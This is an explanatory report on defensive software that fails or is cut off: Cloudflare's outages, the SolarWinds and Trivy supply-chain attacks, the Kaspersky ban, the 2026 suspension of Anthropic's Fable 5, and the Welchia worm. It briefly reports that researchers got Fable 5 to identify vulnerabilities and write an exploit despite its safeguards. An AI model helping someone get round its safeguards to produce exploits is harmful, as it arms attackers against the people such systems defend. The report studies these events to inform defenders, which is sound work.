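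A delay of minutes in opening a scan can harm a hospital patient, and most intruders need longer than that to do serious damage, so a hospital's internal network should fail open. But ransomware can disrupt a hospital for weeks, so the network should fail open only briefly and with someone watching it.

A water plant can usually keep treating and pumping water under its local controllers for some hours without an outside connection. Closing that connection does little harm, while leaving it open might let an attacker change the dose of a chemical. The exception is an unstaffed pumping station that operators run remotely, because nobody can stop a pump there once the link closes. Such a station needs a local safeguard, such as a switch that stops the pump when the tank is full, before its defence can safely fail closed.

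Often a better option than either is what Cloudflare calls "fail stale", in which the software rejects the new file and keeps using the last one that worked. In November, a feature file from an hour earlier would have been almost as good as a new one. This works less well for a list of people allowed to access a system, since the old list would still include an employee dismissed that morning.

### How a kill switch caused the December outage

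The second outage began with an urgent attempt to protect customers from a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular tool for building websites. Researchers had disclosed the flaw in early December. Cloudflare's firewall stores the contents of each request in memory to check for attacks, but it stored only the first 128 kilobytes, while many sites built with React accept up to a megabyte by default. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers started raising this limit to a megabyte, server by server.

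The engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off. They made this second change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

The change used a kill switch designed to disable a faulty rule. Most firewall rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging a request, but an "execute" rule runs another set of rules. The testing tool depended on a rule of this kind, and nobody had used the kill switch on one before. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code still tried to collect their results. Because there were no results, the code failed and the server returned an error to the visitor. This bug had been in the code for years.

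The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had its full effect a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and by 09:12 engineers had reversed the change. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. They were on the old proxy and used a standard set of Cloudflare's rules. (Elsewhere in the same account Cloudflare says that both outages caused errors for nearly all its customers, which is hard to square with 28%.)

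The new proxy, which had done worse in November, did not have the December bug. Running two versions of the proxy limited the damage both times, although Cloudflare had not planned this and will lose the protection once it has moved all its customers to the new one.

### Testing the off switch

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post by an engineer outside Cloudflare, supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and new ways to fail. A kill switch is especially prone to this because people seldom use it, and then mostly on software that is already misbehaving. Its designers should test it in advance on every kind of rule or action it can stop. The US Army will have the same problem with the master kill switch it wants for IRON. For example, if the switch stops an agent halfway through moving a server to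 new firewall rules, the server may be left with neither the old rules nor the new ones.

Operators cannot roll out a kill switch slowly while a defence is doing harm, but on 5 December the testing tool was harming nobody. The engineers could have turned it off on a few servers first and would probably have seen the errors there. It makes sense to keep fast rollout for cases where waiting does damage.

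Cloudflare's promise after the November outage to build more global kill switches was still reasonable. A switch for the bot detector might have saved up to 47 minutes in November, the time between identifying the file as the trigger and stopping its production, but it would not have shortened the two hours of diagnosis. Staff must also be able to reach the switch, and in both outages Cloudflare's own security systems blocked some staff from tools they needed.

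### Checking files that nobody wrote

Cloudflare already knew how to release changes to its bot detector safely. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means, 2024) describes how the company tested new models on many types of traffic and then released them gradually. It also describes an earlier software update that made the detector flag legitimate visitors. Accuracy dropped in each group of data centres as the update reached it, so engineers recognised the update as the cause and reversed it before it reached most data centres.

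The feature file had no such protection, because Cloudflare treated it as data, much as CrowdStrike had treated its rule files. In December a change to a setting was enough to cause an outage. The risk from a file or setting depends on what it can do to the machine that loads it, regardless of whether a person wrote it.

The query produced a file every five minutes, or 288 a day. No person could usefully approve them all, so software has to check them. It could count the features against the proxy's real limit, look for duplicates, and compare the file's size with that of the previous one. Any of these checks would have caught the November file. Loading each file on a real proxy and scoring some sample requests would also catch faults that nobody had thought of. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check the files it generates itself as strictly as those that users submit.

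### What Cloudflare had changed by the end of 2026

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare set out its repair plan, Code Orange. The company promised staged rollouts for configuration changes, safer behaviour after errors and better emergency access for staff, all by the end of March 2026. On 1 May, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the two outages.

Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes in stages through Snapstone, which monitors for problems and automatically reverses changes that cause them. If the proxy cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it fails open or closed depending on the product; the bot detector fails open. Staff have backup ways into 18 essential services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April.

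Cloudflare also wrote a mandatory set of programming rules, which AI reviewers apply to all its code. One rule forbids the shortcut that crashed the new proxy in November. The company claims that such rules would have caught the bugs behind both outages before release. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence for the rules, because Cloudflare wrote them after finding the bugs. The facts here come from Cloudflare's own account.

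The repairs caused an outage on 20 February 2026. As part of Code Orange, engineers were automating the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the automated task was supposed to filter for addresses awaiting deletion. It left the filter's value blank, so it received every address that Cloudflare handled for customers in this way and started deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The whole incident lasted just over six hours.

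A person doing this job by hand would surely have become suspicious well before the thousandth block. Cloudflare had tested requests from customers, but not a task that acted without a request. The damage stopped at a quarter because the task worked through the list gradually. Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker to halt changes that were too fast or too broad, much like the hourly cap suggested earlier for IRON. It did not say in May whether the circuit breaker was working.

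Later faults were smaller. In early June a hardware failure in Dallas caused errors for about 20 minutes, and a bug in security certificates came back two days after Cloudflare had fixed it, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). The number of incidents alone shows little, because random events normally cluster. If 12 plane crashes fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%, according to Surfing Complexity. But the outages of November and December had a common cause, because in both a change reached every server within seconds. They are therefore good evidence that Cloudflare's way of releasing changes had a weakness, but not that its reliability was getting worse.

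Cloudflare has since automated more of its bot detector. At the end of August 2026, Pope announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that the model now retrains continuously and that new weights are deployed to the network automatically. The company also plans to have software write short-lived detection rules and retire them at random intervals, so that attackers cannot learn them. Before a new model takes over, it scores live traffic in "shadow mode", without affecting visitors. Cloudflare rejects the new model if it would treat real people worse than the current one does.

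Shadow mode is a much better check than the feature file had in 2025, at least for wrong scores. It may not help with a model that crashes the proxy as it loads, so the staged rollout and the fallback to an old version still matter. Large customers can decide whether to accept automatic updates, but those who accept them can no longer choose a version. Scores can shift as the model learns, so these customers' blocking rules have the same weakness as IRON's thresholds, and Cloudflare advises them to review the rules periodically.

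## When the supplier is compromised, banned or cut off

The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came from honest mistakes, and both companies worked hard to repair them. Customers cannot always count on their supplier to fix the problem. Attackers hijacked updates from the American software company SolarWinds in 2020, and the US government banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. In June 2026, a US order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models that defenders had only just begun to use.

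### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds' Orion monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment. It holds passwords for many of them, so whoever controls an Orion server can reach much of the network. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside SolarWinds by September 2019. They practised by adding harmless code to Orion. In February 2020 they put a program called SUNSPOT on the machine that built the product. According to CrowdStrike's analysts, who helped SolarWinds investigate, it worked as follows:

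1. Every second, SUNSPOT checked whether the machine was compiling Orion, that is, turning its source code into a program.
2. If so, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor.
3. The machine compiled the backdoor into Orion.
4. SUNSPOT put the original file back.

Programmers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. The attackers altered the file before SolarWinds signed the update with its own key, as it did with every release. The signature was therefore valid, and the attackers did not need to steal the key.

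SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an infected version of its software. On each network, the backdoor waited for about two weeks, checked for security tools and reported the network's name to the attackers. The attackers chose the networks they wanted and shut the backdoor down on most of the others. According to the White House, they went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the installations.

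The attack stayed quiet because the attackers were so selective. A staged rollout would hardly have helped, because no machine crashed and the backdoor stayed dormant until after most rollouts would have finished. EINSTEIN had no signature for the backdoor. In May 2020, Justice Department staff noticed a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar server, but nobody worked out why.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, found the backdoor late that year. Someone had registered a second phone to approve an employee's logins, and the employee told a colleague they knew nothing about it. Investigators traced the intruder to the Orion server and analysed the software. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, almost nine months after the infected updates first went out.

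CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion by noon the next day. The order was necessary, but it took away the agencies' network monitoring just as they began to look for intruders. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy then took over the attackers' domain and used it to trigger a shutdown command in the backdoor. The shutdown did not affect other backdoors that the attackers had already installed.

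SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also sued the company and its security chief. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

### The Trivy scanner in 2026

Attackers used a simpler method in March 2026 against Trivy, an open-source program that searches other software for known vulnerabilities. They used credentials they had stolen from its developer, Aqua Security, to publish a malicious version. They also moved most of the version labels on a component that runs Trivy automatically whenever a programmer changes code, so that the labels pointed to malicious code. Projects that had used the same trusted version label for months now received a program that stole their passwords and keys.

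SolarWinds' attackers had to break into the build process, but Trivy's attackers only needed control of an account that could publish. Scanners like Trivy are good targets because programmers often run them on machines that hold the credentials for publishing their own software, so one compromised defence can lead to another. Users can protect themselves by requesting a file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, instead of by a label that someone can move to a different file. They then have to approve each new version themselves.

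### Quorums, public logs and independent rebuilds

Engineers have three main ways to make an update channel safer than one signature does.

A quorum splits the authority to sign. The supplier gives separate keys to, say, three people and programs its customers' software to accept an update only if at least two have signed it. If thieves have an independent 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, their chance of getting at least two is

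3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A quorum need not slow the supplier down much. If each person is reachable 90% of the time, at least two of the three are reachable 97% of the time. But nobody can sign by hand a file that changes every five minutes, as Cloudflare's did. The Update Framework, an open standard for update systems, handles such files by having a quorum of offline keys authorise an automated key that can sign only one kind of file, such as detection rules. Someone who steals the automated key can't send new program code but can still send bad rules, which can do serious harm, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

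A public log lists every release for anyone to inspect. The supplier submits a hash of each update, and the log repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash covers them all. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. A customer's machine installs an update only if it comes with proof that the log contains it, and for a log of a million releases the proof needs only 20 hashes. If an attacker with stolen keys makes a special version for one ministry, the ministry's machines will refuse it unless he enters it in the log. Once he does, the supplier can see a release it never made, but only if someone there checks the log.

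Independent rebuilding checks whether software was altered during compilation, which a signature doesn't show. A second team compiles the same source code with the same tools, on machines that the first team doesn't control. If developers have removed harmless differences, such as the time of compilation, the two results should be identical and their hashes should match. SolarWinds now builds its software in several separate environments and compares the results.

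| Measure | Would it have stopped the Orion attack? | What it is better at stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of signing keys | No, since authorised staff would have signed the infected file | Theft of one key or one publishing account, as with Trivy |
| Public log | No, since the infected file was an official release, though the log would have listed it | Secret versions sent to chosen customers |
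| Independent rebuild | Yes, before release, unless SUNSPOT was on both build machines | Any tampering between source code and finished program |

A quorum would have helped SolarWinds only if one of the signatories had refused to sign the update unless a rebuild from source matched it. None of the three measures stops malicious code in the source itself.

CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that customers could have neutralised the Orion backdoor by using firewalls to block the software's outgoing connections. A defence that runs partly in its supplier's cloud needs some outgoing connections, but the customer can limit them to the supplier's addresses.

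AI models are harder to check. Rebuilding one means training it again, which costs far too much for a routine check, and small numerical differences between runs usually produce different weights. A public log works for weights that customers install on their own machines. But if the model runs on the supplier's servers, customers receive only its answers and have to trust the supplier about which version produced them.

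### The ban on Kaspersky

Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold one of the world's most popular antivirus products. On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned it from selling its software in the United States. Sales to new customers had to end on 20 July, and updates on 29 September. Americans could legally keep using the software, but it would soon be out of date.

The department gave three main grounds. Russian law could oblige Kaspersky to help the government, the software had access to sensitive data on customers' machines, and the company could use its updates to install malware or could withhold updates that customers needed. Except for the reference to Russia, these grounds apply to any supplier of an installed defence.

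The department's published case rested on what Kaspersky could do and included no proof that it had ever sent customers a malicious update. The company said the decision was based on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns. It had moved some of its data processing to Switzerland and offered to let outsiders check its products, but the department did not think this was enough.

An earlier incident shows that at least the concern about data was realistic. In 2014, Kaspersky's software copied secret hacking tools of the US National Security Agency from the home computer of someone who worked for the agency. Kaspersky confirmed that its software had sent the company an archive of such tools, but said the software had recognised them as malware and the company had deleted the archive. American newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used the software to look for secrets. Outsiders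 cannot tell which account is right, because a sensor that uploads suspicious files for analysis would behave the same way in both cases.

The ban was reasonable for power stations and government offices even without proof of wrongdoing. A government that waits for a malicious update will act too late, and other products were easy to buy. The case is weaker for a home computer, and the same argument would justify almost any country banning American products.

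Kaspersky's withdrawal then showed that a supplier can use its update channel to replace its own software with another company's. Kaspersky arranged for about a million American customers to move to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango. In September 2024, many Windows users found that UltraAV, which they had never heard of, had replaced Kaspersky on their computers. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the move, but some said they had not received the emails or had not understood that the change would be automatic.

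Kaspersky had a good reason to give another company its deep access to customers' computers, since most people would otherwise have done nothing and lost their protection. But the customers had chosen only Kaspersky to have that access. It would have been better to ask each customer first, and to fall back on Microsoft Defender, which is already part of Windows, for those who didn't answer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

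Kaspersky's customers had 100 days to prepare, but Anthropic's customers had none in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had decided that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it released two successors, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, for the public.

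| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government forbids access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. It did not cover American customers, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers,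 who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did little to keep the capability from anyone. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its side. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the order is not public. Its likely basis is a 2018 law under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department often uses this power for sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but had never applied it so broadly.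 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security project disclose.io, adds that the order had no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The process matters as much to defenders as the decision, because it affects whether they can prepare. The Kaspersky ban came with reasons and a timetable, so a hospital could plan how to replace the software, which it could not have done under an unpublished order that took effect at once.

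### Which defenders lost service

Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. The approval of 26 June restored it for more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*), which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for access on 30 June.

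The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and some defenders kept access to the older Mythos Preview. About 200 organisations had been eligible for it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Only the network company Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos publicly confirmed that they were still using it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported the EU's access only on 10 September.

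The practical damage was probably small. Defenders had used Mythos 5 for only three days, mainly to search for vulnerabilities. A search can usually wait two weeks or continue with a weaker model. There are no reports that any network lost its protection against attacks in progress. If agents like those planned for Cyber Shield had depended on Mythos 5 to block intruders, those agents would have stopped on a Friday evening, when few people were at work to take over.

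Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which Anthropic added to satisfy the government. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. These requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. That is a sensible fallback, but a security team whose automated tool relies on Fable 5 may have some of its work moved to a weaker model because of a decision it had no part in.

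Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. This may help catch attackers, but an intruder who broke into Anthropic's servers during that time might find a utility's source code or network details.

### Anthropic's programme for critical infrastructure

On 8 October, three months after the suspension ended, Anthropic (2026) announced a program to build its models into the defence of power grids, water systems and transport. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers AI models, on-site engineers and threat research to the companies that protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

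*Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists eleven partners, including CrowdStrike, Dragos, the equipment maker Rockwell Automation and the Japanese company Hitachi. Anthropic concedes that AI cannot fix much of what makes infrastructure hard to defend. It wants to start with a small group and learn what works.

The programme partly answers an earlier complaint. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that operational technology suppliers resented Glasswing starting with large technology and financial companies. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water. When a model is too dangerous to sell freely, its developer has to decide who gets protected first, with little knowledge of facilities such as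 water plants.

Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude models will work inside the products and services of firms that infrastructure operators already trust. This makes the models easier for small operators to use, but makes it harder for them to see what they depend on. A Japanese railway might buy monitoring from Hitachi without any contract with Anthropic. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, Hitachi, as a foreign company, would lose access to the models, and the railway might learn of its dependence only when the service got worse.

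The programme is currently meant to find and repair vulnerabilities, so losing the model would probably slow the railway's patching but not remove its protection against live attacks. Hitachi points out that operators often cannot stop their equipment to install a patch, which also limits what Claude can change without asking. The risk will grow if the partners let the model act on live systems. Before they do, operators should know which model their supplier uses, what would replace it if it became unavailable, and whether anyone has tested the replacement.

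### National alternatives

The June order strengthened an existing argument for national AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak's *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) cites it as proof that one government can abruptly change who has access to such models. The paper also cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance. It argues that Europe cannot assume an American supplier's promises about safeguards will last, because the US government may press the supplier to change them.

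The European Commission conceded part of this in an action plan on 7 July. According to Sevenard and Cook's summary of the plan in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the most advanced models mostly come from outside the EU, and opaque processes often determine who can use them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagree about whether Europe should build its own capable AI models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run them, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment like that behind the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute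 Tübingen says the French company Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but contracts alone would not have helped in June. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and no promise to a customer could have allowed it to refuse. Röttger's trade threats might deter a government from giving such an order, though a government that sees an urgent danger may ignore them. Rieck's proposal would work against foreign orders, but only if the European model is good enough for defence, even if it isn't the best in the world.

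RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, makes the more practical suggestion that Britain build its own platform that can run different models. The best commercial model would do ordinary tasks, while open-source or British models on local machines would handle secret code. No outside supplier would see everything, and Britain could switch if one became unavailable. Where possible, defenders would also run both kinds of model on the same tasks, so that the government could see which vulnerabilities the national models miss and direct its spending at those gaps.

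Such a platform would suit the NCSC's plan for Cyber Shield. But sharing it across every organisation would be a weakness, because an attacker who controlled it could redirect secret code to an outside model or send every agent to the weakest model. The platform would need the quorums and rebuilds described above at least as much as any commercial product.

### What a second supplier is worth

Many companies doubt that independence is worth the expense and extra work. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research, who finds that most European businesses put productivity and performance first. They use the big American suppliers because these are better and quicker to deploy. Adding a second supplier also means buying another licence, giving staff more training and securing another product.

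A second supplier may also give less protection than it seems to. OpenAI offers a competing programme for infrastructure, with $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). But in the same weeks as Anthropic's suspension, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Fortune (2026) reports that the model went first to government-approved partners. A customer in Germany with contracts at both companies could have been without the newest model from either.

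Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance in a given year of a long interruption for reasons of its own, such as bankruptcy, and each government has a 1% chance of cutting off all its country's suppliers. Suppose also that these events are independent. The chance that a customer has no working supplier at some point, if interruptions in the same year overlap, is then:

| Suppliers | Calculation | Chance per year |
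|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 | 3.0% |
| Two in the same country | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02² | 1.0% |
| Two in different countries | (1 − 0.98 × 0.99)² | 0.09% |

Adding a second supplier in the same country removes about two-thirds of the risk, and almost all of the rest comes from that country's government. If the second supplier is in another country, most of that remaining risk goes too. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever political risk is a large part of the total.

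The calculation covers only withdrawal. A second supplier increases the risk from an attack like the one on SolarWinds if both products run on every machine. If attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each supplier, they have about a 2% chance of compromising at least one. Using one product at half the sites and the other at the rest keeps each site's risk at 1%, but then half the sites lose their defence when either supplier fails.

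For most operators of critical systems, it is better to run one product everywhere and keep a second under contract as a standby, with no access to live systems until it is needed. The standby should regularly process copies of recent alarms so that the operator can set the standby's thresholds before it has to switch.

A standby is worth having if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of losing the supplier, multiplied by the length of the interruption in days and the extra loss per day without a standby. With a 5% chance each year of an 18-day interruption, the expected interruption is 0.9 days a year. A standby that costs $90,000 a year is then worth having if the extra loss would be more than $100,000 a day. A national grid operator might well lose more than that, but a small water utility would not. The utility could share a standby with others, or keep a simple product with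 fixed rules. Such a product would catch fewer new attacks than an AI model, but it would keep working if the model was switched off, because it needs no connection to any supplier.

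## Defensive programs that spread by themselves

A defensive program that spreads by itself reaches machines without anyone agreeing to install it, unlike the software from Kaspersky, SolarWinds and the other suppliers. It breaks into a machine through a security flaw, repairs the machine and uses it to break into the next one. The best-known example, the Welchia worm of 2003, removed another worm but also brought down networks that the other worm had never infected.

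### How Welchia spread

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network, usually without anybody opening a file. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers. Microsoft had published a patch about a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. On 18 August a second worm appeared, known as Welchia or Nachi. It worked as follows:

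1. It sent pings, short messages that ask whether a machine is there, to a great many addresses.
2. If a machine answered, Welchia tried to break in through the flaw that Blaster used or through another one in Microsoft's web server software.
3. It made the new machine download a copy of the worm.
4. It deleted Blaster if it found it, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine.
5. The new copy began to send pings of its own.

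Welchia's repair was unreliable. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (2003) warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the machine vulnerable and make it hard for the owner to install the real patch later. The patch also covered only one of the two flaws that Welchia used.

### The networks it disrupted

The US Navy was among the worst affected. Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 of its PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia had nothing to remove there. In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the security researcher Nicholas Weaver cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable and called this the final nail in the coffin of defensive worms.

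The Navy had spent weeks testing Microsoft's patch and was about to roll it out. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network, said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you". When Symantec produced an update that recognised Welchia, the pings were using so much of the network's capacity that the Navy's contractor struggled to send the update to the PCs, according to a report circulated by Information Security News.

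CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand and that there was trouble with Kentucky state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* adds that the airline's call centres were affected but its flight operations were not.

For nine hours in September, the US State Department could not check visa applicants against its records of suspected terrorists and criminals, so it issued no visas. A spokeswoman said in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* that the Welchia worm never infected the checking system and that the department took the system offline as a precaution. Some of the disruption therefore came from the department's response to the worm. Such a response is normal when a stranger's program appears on a network,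 whatever the program's purpose.

### Why good intent did not limit the damage

Most of the damage came from the search for new machines, which looks the same whether the worm is designed to repair them or to steal from them. If 10,000 infected machines each send 100 pings a second, at 100 bytes per ping, they produce 800 megabits of traffic a second, more than most organisations' connections could carry in 2003. Removing Blaster does not reduce this traffic, because a repaired machine keeps searching.

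Nobody could stop Welchia centrally either, because its author had given it no kill switch and no way to receive a correction. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, the worm was due to delete itself on 1 January 2004. An expiry time is a good safeguard for a ten-minute firewall block, but Welchia's was set more than four months after its release, and the Navy's network had slowed severely within a day or so.

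The same month, a defence that stayed in one place did better. Welchia infected cash machines at two banks because their manufacturer, Diebold, had not patched them. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, reports that the machines' scanning set off the banks' intrusion detection systems, which automatically cut them off from the network. The systems could do this without determining whether Welchia was intended to be helpful. Diebold said that many of the machines were clean again the same day.

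It is also doubtful that Welchia's author meant well. Weaver and Ellis (2006) point out in *White worms don't work* that Welchia opened a backdoor on the machines it infected. They think its author made it remove Blaster because Blaster was a rival that made machines unstable, and made it install the patch to keep other worms out. If so, Welchia is poor evidence of what a careful author could achieve. But Weaver and Ellis also argue against worms whose authors are honest and competent.

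### Why a friendly worm usually loses the race

Weaver and Ellis simulated a race between a malicious worm and an equally fast defensive worm that makes machines immune. The simulated internet had about 4.3 billion addresses and 300,000 vulnerable machines, and each copy of either worm tried 200 random addresses a second. The defenders released their worm from one machine after the malicious worm had infected 30 machines, or 0.01% of the vulnerable ones. In the typical run, the defensive worm saved less than 3% of the vulnerable machines.

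A short calculation shows why. At first, each copy finds new victims at a rate of

200 × 300,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.014 per second

so the number of copies doubles about every 50 seconds. The malicious worm gets from one machine to 30 in about four minutes. From then on both worms grow at the same rate, so there are always about 30 malicious copies for each friendly one, and the friendly worm gets about 1/31 of the machines, or 3%. If the defenders wait until 300 machines are infected, it gets about 0.3%. Even if they release it at the same moment as the attackers, they can expect to save only half.

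Nobody can write and test a worm in four minutes, so the defenders would have to prepare one and let software release it. But the best worm detectors of the time raised just over one false alarm a day, according to Weaver and Ellis. A system that released a worm at every alarm would therefore release one nearly every day in response to a false alarm.

A friendly worm is also hard to keep inside its owner's network. Many organisations use the same private addresses internally, much as many buildings have a room 101. A worm restricted to its company's address range could therefore keep spreading if an employee took an infected laptop to a customer's office that uses the same range. Breaking into the customer's machines is a crime in most countries, even if the worm repairs them. If a government's worm does damage abroad, the other country may treat it as an attack.

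Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which the owner installs a small program beforehand that receives and applies updates. It can be faster than any worm because it does not have to search for machines, and it reaches only those that have the program. CrowdStrike's faulty update was limited to its customers' machines in the same way, but it still reached 8.5 million of them. Weaver and Ellis concede that malware often disables patch management on machines that are already infected. It also cannot help owners who never installed it, so somebody else may have to act on their machines.

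### Clean-ups with a warrant

The US government has done this several times, with a court's permission and without using a worm. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let an intruder send commands to a server. Owners removed thousands of them, but the FBI (2021) says hundreds remained at the end of March, even though it had published advice with CISA on 10 March.

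On 13 April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed many of the rest. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that the FBI sent a command through each web shell, which made the server delete only that web shell. The FBI did not ask the owners first but relied on a warrant. Since 2016, US court rules have let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in many parts of the country. IAPP's *FBI accessed computers to delete Microsoft Exchange hacks* (2021) reports that the web shells belonged to one early hacking group, and that the FBI was trying to notify the owners.

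The Justice Department pointed out that the FBI did not patch the servers or expel intruders who had already moved further into a network. The servers could therefore be hacked again. But patching a stranger's mail server might have interrupted email, and the FBI could not have known what else depended on that server. The FBI accepted a smaller benefit for much less risk, whereas Welchia patched and restarted every machine it could.

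The second operation, made public in January 2025, removed PlugX, malware that hackers backed by China had used for years. French police had got into the network that controlled PlugX and found that they could send infected computers a command to delete it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The FBI tested the commands and found that they did not interfere with a computer's legitimate functions or collect the contents of files. It then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and by the time the last expired on 3 January 2025 it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department (2025). The FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

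| | Welchia | Exchange web shells | PlugX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | Nobody | A federal court | A federal court, in nine warrants |
| Way into the machine | Two flaws in Microsoft software | The intruders' own web shell | The malware's own control channel |
| Action | Delete Blaster, patch, restart, spread | Copy and delete the web shell | Delete the malware |
| Machines in the US | Tens of thousands at least | Hundreds | About 4,258 |
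| Notice to owners | None | Afterwards, where the FBI could find them | Through internet providers |

Neither operation had to break into machines to search the internet, because the intruders had already left a way in. The command could not spread, so it never put more machines at risk than were infected.

### Acting without the owner's consent

The case for these operations is that a hacked machine endangers other people as well as its owner. The Exchange server owners had also received a month of public warnings, and a command that deletes one malicious file is unlikely to do much harm. Many owners would surely have agreed to the deletion if the FBI had been able to reach them in time.

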